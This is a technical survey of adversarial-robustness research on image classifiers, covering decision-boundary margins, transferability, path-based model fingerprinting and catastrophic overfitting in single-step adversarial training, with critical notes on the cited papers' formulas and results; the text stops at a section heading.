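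Steps to failure, the number of attack steps before the model misclassifies an image, adds information that robust accuracy leaves out. With a fixed step size, it roughly measures the image's distance to the decision boundary, and some training methods use it to weight examples. It provides little information about images that survive the whole attack, because their paths don't cross the boundary within the attack's budget.

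### How the margin changes during training

Minimum-norm attacks avoid that limit. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) used DeepFool to track the margin during training for a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST and a fully connected network on MNIST. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), they measured the average L2 and L∞ distances to the boundary for 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images.

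Before training, the images lay very close to the boundary. The average margin rose sharply during the first epoch, then declined, and it kept declining late in training, when accuracy was barely changing. It was about the same for training and test images. So after the first epoch, ordinary training moved the boundary towards the images, including the training images.

Adversarial training largely prevented this. When PGD examples replaced half of each batch, the average margin on Fashion-MNIST fell only slightly after the first epoch. On MNIST it rose slightly, and the L2 margin ended nearly twice as large as under ordinary training, even though the PGD attack used an L∞ budget.

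Misclassified images were closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and their margins shrank in both kinds of training. Mickisch and colleagues suggest that the cross-entropy loss causes this by penalizing errors, which pulls the boundary towards misclassified images until it passes them. An image that the boundary has just passed is correctly classified but still very close to it, which lowers the average margin of correctly classified images. This can't be the whole explanation, because the margins of correctly classified images shrank more generally.

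The margins shrank while test error was still falling, which is evidence against overfitting as the cause. The network was also large enough to combine high accuracy with large margins, at least on MNIST, where the same architecture reached near-optimal test error with much larger margins under adversarial training. Mickisch and colleagues leave the cause open.

Their distances are upper bounds, so part of the decline could reflect DeepFool getting better at finding nearby boundary points as the network changed. They recommend checking the results with other attacks or with formal lower bounds. The evidence is also limited to simple images. The abstract mentions CIFAR-10, but according to an appendix, those results will appear in a later version.

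### How far apart two models' boundaries lie

Two networks trained separately for the same task have different weights, but their boundaries can still be close together. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues measured how close by drawing a straight line from an image and finding where each model's prediction first changes. If two models' predictions first change at distances d₁ and d₂ from the image, their boundaries are |d₁ − d₂| apart along that line.

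"The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples" compares the decision boundaries of a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network on MNIST, two models at a time. It measures the distance from an image to each model's boundary in three kinds of direction: towards an adversarial example for the first model, towards the nearest test image of another class, and towards a random input that the first model assigns to another class. The boundary was closest in the adversarial direction and farthest in the random one. In most cases, the two models' boundaries were closer to each other than the image was to either.

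When two neural networks were compared along the adversarial direction, the first model's boundary was an average L2 distance of 1.64 from the image, and the second model's boundary was 0.32 from the first, about a fifth of that distance. An attack that goes only a little past the first boundary will therefore often cross the second too, which is why adversarial examples for one model frequently fool another.

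When the second network had adversarial training, the gap grew to 0.63. The gap and the first distance add up to 2.27, well below the perturbation length of 5 that Tramèr and colleagues used, so their attacks still transferred. They conclude that adversarial training barely moves the boundary. Their conclusion applies to the early forms of adversarial training available at the time, and it fits poorly with the much larger MNIST margins that Mickisch and colleagues later found after training on PGD examples.

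The boundaries were also close in many directions. Tramèr and colleagues looked for perturbations at right angles to one another that each had a component of at least α along the gradient, where α = 1 means fully aligned. At most 1/α² such directions can exist, so the limit is 44 when α = 0.15. For a fully connected MNIST network, they found an average of 44 directions that led to a wrong prediction, and about 25 of these also caused errors in a second network. For a pair of convolutional networks, the averages were about 15 and 2. The amount of nearby boundary that two models share therefore depends heavily on the architecture, and it can't be measured from a single path.

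### Flatter boundaries and easier searches

Adversarial training also flattens the boundary, as Paiton and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword*, Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021) credit this observation to two 2019 papers and study how the flatter boundary affects attackers. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used image network, with an adversarially trained one on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

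On 1,000 images, DeepFool needed an average L2 change of 0.209 for the ordinary network and 3.618 for the adversarially trained one, about 17 times as much. But it took fewer steps on the adversarially trained network, with a median of two instead of four and a maximum of four instead of fifteen. DeepFool calculates each step as if the classifier were linear, so its steps are more accurate when the scores are close to linear. For one example image, Rahmati and colleagues also traced the difference between the scores of the original and adversarial classes, both along DeepFool's path and along the straight line to the adversarial image. The values on the two routes were much closer to each other in the adversarially trained network than in the ordinary one.

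A robust model can take more steps to fool than a less robust one under PGD, but fewer under DeepFool. PGD's steps have a fixed size, so it needs more of them to reach a more distant boundary, whereas DeepFool's step count mainly reflects how nonlinear the model's scores are. Comparing models by step count makes sense only when the step size is fixed.

Label-only attacks should also benefit from a flat boundary, because its direction is easier to estimate. Rahmati and colleagues tested this on 300 images with the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and GeoDA, which assumes a nearly flat boundary. They report the robustness gain, which is the perturbation needed to fool the adversarially trained network divided by the perturbation needed to fool the ordinary one. The gain was lower than DeepFool's 17 for all three attacks and rose as they made more queries.

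A low gain can result from too few queries, so it doesn't by itself show that flatness helped the attacker. With few queries, a label-only attack stops far from the nearest boundary point on both networks. If it stops at a distance of 5 on the ordinary network and 10 on the adversarially trained one, the gain is 2, mainly because the search on the ordinary network is so far from finished. Comparing attacks gives better evidence. GeoDA and HopSkipJump found perturbations of almost equal size on the ordinary network, but GeoDA found much smaller ones on the adversarially trained network for the same number of queries. Every attack still needed a larger perturbation to fool the adversarially trained network, so flattening reduced the benefit of adversarial training without cancelling it.

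### Identifying a copied model by its paths

A company that offers a model online may suspect that a competitor's service runs a stolen copy. Model fingerprinting lets the company test this without access to the competitor's weights. It sends the service images on which the original model gives characteristic labels, and checks whether the service predicts the same ones.

Most fingerprinting methods use individual images near the original model's decision boundary. IPGuard searches for such images directly. CAE uses other models to select adversarial examples that carry over to copies, and UAP adds one perturbation that works on many images. These methods can miss a copy if a thief modifies it, for instance by training it further, because this may shift its boundary past the stored images. They can also wrongly flag an independently trained model that matches the original on those images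 by chance, since the two models' boundaries may be close together.

*United We Stand, Divided We Fall* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ADV-TRA, which uses whole attack paths instead. Some points on a path lie well before the boundary and others well past it, so a shift in the boundary that changes the labels of the closest points doesn't change the labels of the others.

#### Building the path

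A normal PGD path would be awkward to use because the number of steps it takes to reach the boundary varies from image to image. ADV-TRA fixes the number of steps and adjusts their sizes. Starting from an image x₀, it moves towards a chosen target class:

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − sᵢ · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(xᵢ), y_target))

The minus sign makes each step lower the loss for the target class. If the path has l steps, only the last point should receive the target label. The method multiplies all the step sizes by a factor below 1 if the path reaches the target class too early, and divides them by that factor if it arrives too late.

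The brake loss, one of two further terms that shape the steps, makes them shorter near the boundary, where detail matters most. It is the sum of (α · sᵢ − sᵢ₊₁)² over successive step lengths sᵢ, and is zero when each step is α times as long as the one before. Xu and colleagues use α = 0.9, so a first step of 0.010 should be followed by one of 0.009.

The forward loss should stop the path from going backwards, but its printed formula has the wrong sign. It adds up sᵢ over all the steps for which sᵢ is negative, and the method minimizes the result. A step of −0.01 therefore lowers the loss by 0.01, so the term rewards the backward steps it should prevent. The combined objective also has no minimum, because steps that keep the ratio of 0.9 but become ever more negative leave the brake loss at zero while the forward loss falls without limit. Using −sᵢ in the sum would correct the error. The experiments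 may not have been affected, because the term is zero as long as every step stays positive.

After reaching the boundary, the path continues into the target class with the same step sizes in reverse order. For example, if steps of 0.010 and 0.009 come before the crossing, steps of 0.009 and 0.010 follow it. This puts points on both sides, since a thief's changes could move the boundary either way. The last point then becomes the start of a path to another class. Linking ten such pieces with four points each gives a path of 40 points through several classes.

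#### Comparing the labels

The owner sends every point on the path to the suspect model and calculates the mutation rate, which is the share of points that the suspect labels differently from the original model. If 12 of 40 labels differ, the mutation rate is 0.3. A path counts as a match when its mutation rate is below 0.5, and the detection rate is the share of paths that match.

Xu and colleagues describe the 0.5 threshold as equivalent to random guessing, which is true only with two classes. A model that picked one of ten labels at random would disagree with the original on 90% of points. The threshold is better understood as a majority vote that happens to fall between the rates for copies and for models that are not copies.

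Their main test used a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, 50 modified copies of it, and 50 independently trained models. The table gives some of their results. Pruning means removing the weights closest to zero.

| Suspect model | Average mutation rate | IPGuard detection | CAE detection | UAP detection | ADV-TRA detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, last layer fine-tuned | 4.3% | 97.8% | 95.6% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
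| Copy, last layer reset and all layers retrained | 14.3% | 62.1% | 66.3% | 71.9% | 76.3% |
| Copy, 40% of weights pruned | 6.4% | 78.3% | 89.4% | 93.4% | 94.5% |
| Copy, 80% of weights pruned | 25.7% | 58.7% | 62.8% | 63.4% | 67.8% |
| Copy, adversarial training at ε = 0.001 | 23.8% | 42.3% | 42.1% | 51.3% | 75.8% |
| Copy, adversarial training at ε = 0.01 | 39.4% | 16.2% | 15.8% | 34.8% | 61.2% |
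| Copy, adversarial training at ε = 0.1 | 20.5% | 18.4% | 25.6% | 40.2% | 62.8% |
| Independent, same architecture and data | 71.4% | 63.1% | 56.1% | 41.2% | 14.3% |
| Independent, different architecture and data | 78.7% | 35.7% | 21.9% | 31.3% | 11.6% |

Paths gave no advantage after light fine-tuning, when single images still worked. They helped most after adversarial training. At ε = 0.01, IPGuard matched only 16.2% of its images on the copy, compared with 63.1% on an innocent model with the same architecture and data, so it would have flagged the innocent model instead of the copy. ADV-TRA's lowest detection rate for a copy was 61.2%, and its highest for an innocent model was 14.3%.

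ADV-TRA was less reliable on ImageNet. After 50 epochs of retraining all layers, its detection rate fell to 29.0%, still above the rates for innocent models. Pruning 90% of the weights reduced it to 11.4%, within the range for innocent models, although the pruned model also lost much of its accuracy. Xu and colleagues summarize the separation with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen copy has a higher detection rate than a randomly chosen innocent model. ADV-TRA's AUC was 1.00 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 0.96 on ImageNet, compared with 0.91, 0.92 and 0.85 respectively for UAP.

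A thief can also copy a model without obtaining its weights, by training a new model on the original's answers. This is called model extraction. Xu and colleagues report F1 scores, which account for both missed detections and false alarms. On CIFAR-100, ADV-TRA scored 0.90 for copies made with PRADA and 0.93 for those made with Knockoff, while UAP scored 0.85 and 0.87. A third extraction method needs no real images and uses only the original's predicted labels. Its copies resembled the original less, and the scores fell to 0.67 for ADV-TRA and 0.51 for UAP.

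#### Where the advantage comes from

These results depend partly on how many classes a path visits, which Xu and colleagues varied in a separate experiment. A path that crossed only the boundary between two classes could do worse than UAP's separate images. Performance improved sharply from two classes to six, after which it was close to perfect on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Crossing several boundaries therefore matters more than sampling one boundary at several distances.

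ADV-TRA also uses more queries than the other methods. Each method started from 100 clean images, but on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, ADV-TRA turned each image into a path of 40 points, for a total of 4,000 queries. Taking a majority vote over many labels separates models more clearly. On innocent models with the original's architecture and training data, for example, 28.6% of the labels agreed with the original's, but only 14.3% of the paths counted as matches. Giving every method the same number of queries would show how much of the gain comes from the vote.

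Separation was perfect for paths of 20 to 180 points, but the AUC fell to 0.942 at 320 points because some paths had such small steps that they got stuck before reaching the boundary. Strong braking has the same effect because, at α = 0.3, the tenth step is about 50,000 times shorter than the first.

### How far past the boundary a fingerprint should lie

A fingerprint just past the boundary stops working if the boundary moves slightly, while one far past it survives larger changes but is more likely to also fool models that weren't copied from the original. In *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) derive limits on how far past the boundary a fingerprint should be and use them in a method called AnaFP.

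They start with a clean image x that the model classifies confidently, and use the Carlini and Wagner attack to estimate the smallest change δ that reaches the boundary. The fingerprint is x + τδ, where τ is greater than 1. At τ = 1.25, for example, it lies a quarter of the margin past the boundary. The limits are

1 + 2e / (c · ‖δ‖₂) < τ < M / (2L · ‖δ‖₂)

The lower limit protects against changes to a copy. Here e is the most that a thief's modifications can change any class score at the fingerprint, and c is the length of the margin function's gradient at the boundary. The modifications could lower the fingerprint class's score by e and raise the original class's score by e, so the fingerprint class must lead by more than 2e. Past the boundary, its lead grows by about c per unit of distance, reaching (τ − 1) · c · ‖δ‖₂ at the fingerprint. Requiring this lead to exceed 2e gives the lower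 limit.

The upper limit keeps independently trained models from being mistaken for copies. M is the smallest value of the margin function at the clean image among these models, and L is the fastest rate at which their scores can change with distance. Over a distance of τ‖δ‖₂, the correct class's score can fall by at most L · τ‖δ‖₂, and a rival's can rise by at most the same amount. If the total, 2L · τ‖δ‖₂, is less than M, every independent model still predicts the original class, while the protected model and its copies predict the fingerprint class.

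In the earlier linear example, ‖δ‖₂ is 2.4 and c is 5. If e = 1.5, M = 12 and L = 1.5, then τ must be between 1.25 and 1.67, so the fingerprint should lie at a distance of 0.6 to 1.6 past the boundary. AnaFP searches for the τ that is farthest from both limits. It has to test a range of values because e depends on where the fingerprint lies.

Often no fingerprint can satisfy both limits. The protected model's margin function falls to zero over the distance ‖δ‖₂, so its value at the clean image can't exceed 2L‖δ‖₂, where L is measured on the protected model. If an independent model has the same M and L, the upper limit is therefore at most 1 and no fingerprint qualifies. For one to qualify, independent models have to be more confident at the clean image than the protected model, or change more slowly in the chosen direction.

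This proved restrictive in the experiments. Yang, Geng and colleagues estimate e from six modified copies, and M and L from six independent models. On CIFAR-10, they found no valid fingerprints with near-worst-case values of M and L, and 56 with median values, which gave an AUC of 0.957. Looser limits allowed 1,158 fingerprints but reduced the AUC to 0.896. About half the reference models violate each assumed bound when it is set at the median, so that version of the method is not guaranteed to work for every copy and every innocent model. The lower limit is also approximate, since it assumes that the margin function is linear just past the boundary. The formula is still useful for choosing distances, which earlier methods set by trial and error.

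*IrisFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead places fingerprints near the point where all the classes' regions meet. It aims for probabilities in which one class has a modest lead and the rest are equal. With ten classes, the leading class might have 30% and each of the others about 7.8%, which is a lead of about 22 percentage points even though the image is close to every boundary. Near an ordinary two-class boundary, a point with probabilities of 55% and 45% has a lead of only 10 percentage points. Each fingerprint also contains several slightly different images with different expected labels, so a model that isn't a copy would have to reproduce a pattern of labels to be mistaken for one.

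### A later test of path fingerprints

Yang, Geng and colleagues also tested ADV-TRA, and it did considerably worse than in its original evaluation. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and compared 120 copies of it, 20 for each of six kinds of modification, with 120 independent models. ADV-TRA's AUC was 0.878, while AnaFP's was 0.957 and UAP's was 0.850.

| Change to the CIFAR-10 copy | AnaFP, AUC | ADV-TRA, AUC | UAP, AUC |
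|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.979 | 0.923 | 0.868 |
| Adversarial training | 0.983 | 0.742 | 0.783 |
| Distillation | 0.756 | 0.660 | 0.679 |
| Noise added to weights, then fine-tuning | 0.978 | 0.895 | 0.870 |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 0.989 | 0.857 | 0.876 |

In distillation, a new network learns to imitate the original's outputs. Every method did poorly on distilled copies, and on CIFAR-100 ADV-TRA's AUC was 0.561, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Xu and colleagues had left extracted models out of the test in which ADV-TRA scored 1.00, so their set of copies was easier in this respect.

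Two tests disagree about adversarially trained copies. Xu and colleagues found a wide gap between these copies and innocent models, and ADV-TRA did far better than UAP. In the 2026 test, UAP did slightly better than ADV-TRA. Distillation doesn't explain that result, but the two tests used different networks and training settings. A group proposing a competing method ran the 2026 test, and it may not have tuned ADV-TRA as carefully as its own.

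The 2026 figures are also slightly inconsistent. The overall AUC should be the average of the six separate AUCs, because each modification has the same number of copies and the innocent models are the same in every test. For ADV-TRA that average is 0.846, which would put it level with UAP, but the reported figure is 0.878. ADV-TRA's lead over single-point methods therefore depends on the test conditions. The two evaluations disagree most on adversarial training, where ADV-TRA's original advantage was largest.

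## When a point partway along the path fails and the endpoint does not

An attack normally does more damage the farther it goes along its path, but catastrophic overfitting reverses this. A model trained on FGSM examples can learn to correctly classify images with the full FGSM perturbation but misclassify the same images with only a fraction of it. Its accuracy under FGSM then looks excellent, but PGD, which can end closer to the clean image, fools it almost every time.

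Suppose the margin function is 1.5 at a clean image, then −0.8, −0.3, 0.4, 1.2 and 2.0 at successive fifths of the way to the FGSM endpoint. The model is right at both ends, and the margin is larger at the endpoint. But the line crosses the decision boundary twice, once in the first fifth and again between two and three fifths. Bisection can't start from these two ends because it needs ends with different labels, so finding the failure requires testing points in between.

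### The distorted interval

Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, call this decision boundary distortion. To measure it, they take the set N of images that the model classifies correctly both before and after the full FGSM step, and find the share that fail somewhere in between:

distortion = |{ x in N : the prediction at x + k · ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ) is wrong for some k between 0 and 1 }| / |N|

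They test 100 points on each line, so the measure can miss an interval narrower than about a hundredth of the step.

Kim and colleagues followed 200 epochs of FGSM training with a random start on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255. Distortion first appeared at epoch 22, when accuracy under seven-step PGD dropped sharply. It disappeared around epoch 45 and the model recovered, but the distortion returned after epoch 72 and the model never regained its robustness. Distortion never appeared in two-step PGD training or in TRADES, a multi-step method that penalizes differences between predictions on clean and attacked images.

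They attribute this to FGSM training using only points at the full distance ε. Lowering the loss there can raise it closer to the picture, and training does not penalize that increase. During the final collapse, the average PGD perturbation shrank and the squared length of the input gradient rose to about 35 times its earlier value. Both changes are consistent with a new piece of boundary close to the picture. The timing links distortion to the collapse, but measurements made once per epoch can't show which came first.

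### The order of events

In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM, and training collapsed at epoch 13. They then resumed training from epoch 12 for four more epochs of 196 batches each and tested the model batch by batch. They measured accuracy at 20%, 60% and 100% of the FGSM perturbation, and used DeepFool to estimate the L2 distance to the boundary.

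| Batches after epoch 12 | Accuracy under ten-step PGD | Accuracy along the FGSM direction | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 140 | Still robust | Lower at larger fractions | |
| 140 to 392 | Falls to zero | Rises at all three fractions, to almost the same level | Distance to the boundary falls; DeepFool needs more steps |
| 392 to 784 | Stays at zero | Starts to fall at 20% | Input gradients grow quickly |

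PGD accuracy had therefore reached zero before the 20% point began to fail. In the middle stage, the boundary had moved closer to the images, but in directions that FGSM didn't take, so no fraction of the FGSM step reduced accuracy much. The distorted interval appeared after the collapse, when accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the perturbation and rose towards the endpoint.

This is evidence, though not conclusive, that the interval did not cause the collapse. Testing three fractions can miss an interval that testing 100 points would find, and average accuracy can rise even while a few images develop such an interval.

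A second experiment is harder to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' explanation. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained another model with a single L∞ DeepFool jump, whose length adapts to each image. The model began to lose robustness at epoch 36 and had none left by about epoch 65, yet no new boundary formed along the attack's direction, and larger fractions of the jump still did more damage than smaller ones. The jumps had become too short to be effective. Catastrophic overfitting can therefore happen without a distorted interval. In both cases, the boundary moved closer to the clean images and the training attack stopped finding the errors this created.

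### Warning signs along the path

A change in the gradient's direction along the path can reveal the collapse even when the attack rarely succeeds. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, studied this with the Frank-Wolfe attack, which replaces PGD's projection with a weighted average:

δₖ₊₁ = (1 − γₖ) · δₖ + γₖ · ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x + δₖ), y))

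Here δₖ is the perturbation after k steps and γₖ is a weight between 0 and 1. Each step moves towards the corner of the permitted region that the current gradient selects. If no gradient sign changes, every step moves towards the same corner and the perturbation reaches the greatest possible L2 length, ε√d for d pixel values. Sign changes make it shorter. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts call the ratio ‖δ‖₂ / (ε√d) distortion. It falls when the model collapses, whereas Kim and colleagues' unrelated measure of the same name rises.

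With two steps, the first perturbation is the FGSM endpoint, so the attack compares the gradient at the clean image with the gradient at that endpoint. If a share s of the signs differ, the ratio is √(1 − 4sγ(1 − γ)). For γ = 1/2, it is 0.95 when 10% of the signs change and 0.84 when 30% do. As few as 10% of the signs changed in robust models, while more than 30% always changed in collapsed models.

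In a 30-epoch run of FGSM training, the ratio was high at epoch 15, when the model was most robust, and dropped as the collapse began at about epoch 23. The two-step attack detected this while fooling the model only 16% of the time. PGD doesn't provide the same signal, because with large steps it ends near a corner regardless of the gradients.

The ratio fell at the same time as PGD accuracy, so it detects a collapse but may not predict one. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, found an earlier sign by measuring the cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's every 50 batches. The cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before PGD accuracy dropped. That is less than one epoch at Pan's batch size, and none of the once-per-epoch statistics Pan tried gave a consistent warning. Weak attacks can mislead, since accuracy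 under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was defeating the model.

### Training on the first fraction that fails

Kim and colleagues' remedy is to check several points on the line during training. For each image, the method

1. picks a random starting perturbation η within the budget and computes the prediction and the loss gradient at x + η;
2. forms the full perturbation δ = η + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ), with α = 1.25ε;
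3. computes the predictions at c evenly spaced checkpoints, x + δ/c, x + 2δ/c and so on up to x + δ;
4. trains on the first checkpoint with a wrong prediction, on x + δ if every prediction is right, or on the clean image if the prediction in the first step was already wrong.

The printed pseudocode omits the sign in the second step. It also uses 1 instead of c as the default in the fourth step, which would keep every training example at or before the first checkpoint. The accompanying text gives the rule as stated above.

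In the example at the start of this section, four checkpoints would catch the failure at 25% of the step, but two checkpoints, at 50% and 100%, would miss it. Two were still enough to prevent the collapse in the experiments, so the method probably works more by keeping intervals from forming than by finding them. It also depends on choosing the attack size separately for each image, not just on increasing it gradually. When Kim and colleagues gave ordinary FGSM training the same average perturbation as the method at every epoch, it still collapsed.

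If a backward pass takes as much compute as a forward pass, FGSM training needs four passes per batch, two for the attack and two for the weight update. The checkpoints bring the total to c + 4, compared with six for two-step PGD. The method therefore needs more passes than two-step PGD when c is above 2, but in practice it was slightly faster even at c = 4. The checkpoints also need no extra memory for gradients.

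| Training on CIFAR-10, 200 epochs, ε = 8/255 | Clean accuracy | FGSM | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 84.5% | 95.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.2 |
| Checkpoints, c = 2 | 86.8% | 48.3% | 32.5% | 30.9% | 3.5 |
| Checkpoints, c = 3 | 87.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% | 32.3% | 3.9 |
| Checkpoints, c = 4 | 87.8% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 32.2% | 4.4 |
| GradAlign | 83.9% | 44.3% | 31.7% | 30.9% | 13.6 |
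| Two-step PGD | 86.6% | 49.7% | 36.0% | 34.8% | 4.5 |
| Seven-step PGD | 84.4% | 51.5% | 40.5% | 39.4% | 11.1 |

The collapsed model did better on FGSM images than on clean ones. The checkpoint method prevented the collapse and had the best clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy was below that of two-step PGD. Robust accuracy is low across the board for this network, probably because 200 epochs is long enough for robust overfitting. The checkpoint method reached nearly 100% accuracy under PGD on its training images.

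Training on the first failing checkpoint probably reduces robustness somewhat too. Kim and colleagues describe the selected examples as stronger than the endpoint, which can be true on a distorted line. On an ordinary line, where the margin function falls steadily, the first failing checkpoint has a lower loss than the endpoint and is the weaker example. PGD with early stopping also selects the first failing point, but on a multi-step path.

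Later tests were less favourable to the checkpoint method. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts fine-tuned ordinary networks for 30 epochs. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the checkpoint method reached 39.65% accuracy under AutoAttack, ahead of GradAlign at 36.42% and FGSM with a random start at 35.97%. Two-step PGD reached 44.12% in 15.3 minutes, only 1.4 minutes longer than the checkpoint method. At 16/255, the checkpoint method needed 12 checkpoints to reach 14.99% under AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy fell to 33.18%. Two-step PGD took less time and reached 16.49% under AutoAttack, with 63.21% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, the checkpoint method did slightly worse than FGSM with a random start alone.

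Tsiligkaridis and Roberts were promoting their own method, which halves the number of attack steps when the Frank-Wolfe ratio is high and adds two when it is low. It reached 45.09% on CIFAR-10 in 16.9 minutes. But their comparison of the checkpoint method with two-step PGD doesn't depend on that method, and it leaves little reason to choose checkpoints. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) tested more than twenty methods under common settings and also found that the checkpoint method had high clean accuracy but weak robustness. On CIFAR-100, it scored 66.79% on clean images but only 18.83% under AutoAttack.

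### Remedies that don't sample the path

Other methods keep a single attack step and change its noise, its size or the training loss.

A random start is the simplest change, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) showed in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that it doesn't prevent the collapse. In Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's experiments, it only raised the largest safe budget from 5/255 to 8/255. Dropping the projection after the step raised that budget to 11/255 and, at 8/255, raised accuracy under 50-step PGD from 43.57% to 47.56%. N-FGSM also skips the projection, and it draws its noise from a range wider than the budget.

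GradAlign (Andriushchenko and Flammarion) adds a penalty of 1 − cos(∇ₓ ℓ(x), ∇ₓ ℓ(x + η)), averaged over random perturbations η within the budget. This keeps the gradient's direction similar throughout the permitted region, so a single gradient step remains a good way to find adversarial examples. The penalty requires second derivatives, which slows training.

Local linearization directly penalizes the error of the straight-line estimate, |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ · ∇ₓ ℓ(x)|. With this penalty and a floor under the training loss, Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, reached 50.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD, compared with 49.0% for ten-step TRADES. Under AutoAttack, TRADES did better, with 46.4% to their method's 45.8%. They report 44.1% for GradAlign and 32.2% for the checkpoint method. The checkpoint method's results almost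 exactly match those that Kim and colleagues published for c = 4, so they may not come from a new test.

Adaptive methods vary the step size because no single size suits every image. When Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli varied the step in plain FGSM training, a step of 5/255 gave 36.38% accuracy under PGD, and 6/255 gave 0.11%. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, sorted the training images by average gradient length and found that the 10% with the longest gradients became distorted first. Their method, ATAS, sets each image's step to γ/(c + √v), where v is a running average of its squared gradient length and γ and c are constants, so images with longer gradients get smaller steps. Combined with a random start, ATAS avoided this collapse with an average step of 10.8/255. It needs no extra passes because the attack already computes the gradient.

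Pan and Yao's benchmark gives the fairest comparison of several of these remedies. All the models below are ResNet-18s trained for 100 epochs with weight averaging (a running average of the network's weights). Pan and Yao ran each method three times and kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD.

| Method, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, mean ± standard deviation | Minutes |
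|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 77.66% | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 94 |
| ELLE, local linearity penalty | 77.78% | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 49 |
| LIET, training attack without label information | 80.68% | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 43 |
| NuAT, penalty on score changes across a batch | 80.98% | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 49 |
| Multi-step PGD | 82.36% | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 117 |

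N-FGSM matches GradAlign in about a third of the time. ELLE's large spread is consistent with two normal runs and one collapsed run, so a linearity penalty doesn't guarantee stability. Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. Those methods surpass it easily only when PGD training omits weight averaging, which lowers its score to 44.33%. With averaging, PGD training leads NuAT by 0.4 points but takes more than twice as long.

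### The cause and the best remedy in recent work

Researchers still disagree about why the collapse starts. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* attributes it to abnormal examples, on which the attack step lowers the loss instead of raising it. A few of these examples appear before the collapse, and penalizing them prevents it. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, a version of this penalty reached 47.38% under AutoAttack, no better than N-FGSM. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* attributes the collapse to gradients concentrated in a few pixel values, and changes the norm of the attack step to compensate. This method reaches 49.62% when combined with a noisy start and a consistency term.

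Two other explanations concern what the model learns. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed model has almost completely forgotten features shared between classes, but this could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the FGSM perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a planted pattern that a model learns to associate with a label. This would explain why a collapsed model can do better on FGSM images than on clean ones.

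Pan's explanation concerns the model's weights, which he saved along with their running average every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged model stayed at 44 to 46% under PGD throughout. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69 to 77% of the robustness, so minimizing the loss puts almost no pressure on the weights to undo the change.

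This is a better explanation of why a collapsed model doesn't recover than of why the collapse begins. Pan attributes the start of the collapse to random drift with no persistent direction, but he made these measurements on plain FGSM training, where he says the drift does have a persistent direction.

He also found that images fail in stages, and those with the smallest margin function at the clean image fail first. Images failed in a similar order on a separately trained model, with a rank correlation of 0.48. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding about long gradients, because a small margin function and a long gradient both suggest that the boundary is close.

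Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD falls too far below its best value. He adds this to a single-step method with two penalties on the difference between clean and attacked scores. That method collapsed in half its CIFAR-10 runs without the reset and in none with it. With the reset, AutoAttack accuracy averaged 50.45%, about the same as multi-step PGD's 50.49%. On CIFAR-100, the new method reached 27.15%, 0.25 points above multi-step PGD, with about half the computation.

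These are the best results so far for a fast method under the benchmark's settings, though Pan also co-wrote the benchmark and nobody has independently reproduced the results yet. The reset alone isn't enough, since it fails on plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually drifts too.

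## Why points near the boundary are informative for training

The checkpoint method trains on the first failing point to prevent catastrophic overfitting. Researchers have also argued for training on points near the boundary crossing in ordinary multi-step training, where the endpoint is actually misclassified and the path usually crosses the boundary only once. Most of their arguments concern how training on a given point changes the weights, and therefore where the boundary moves.

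### The size of the gradient

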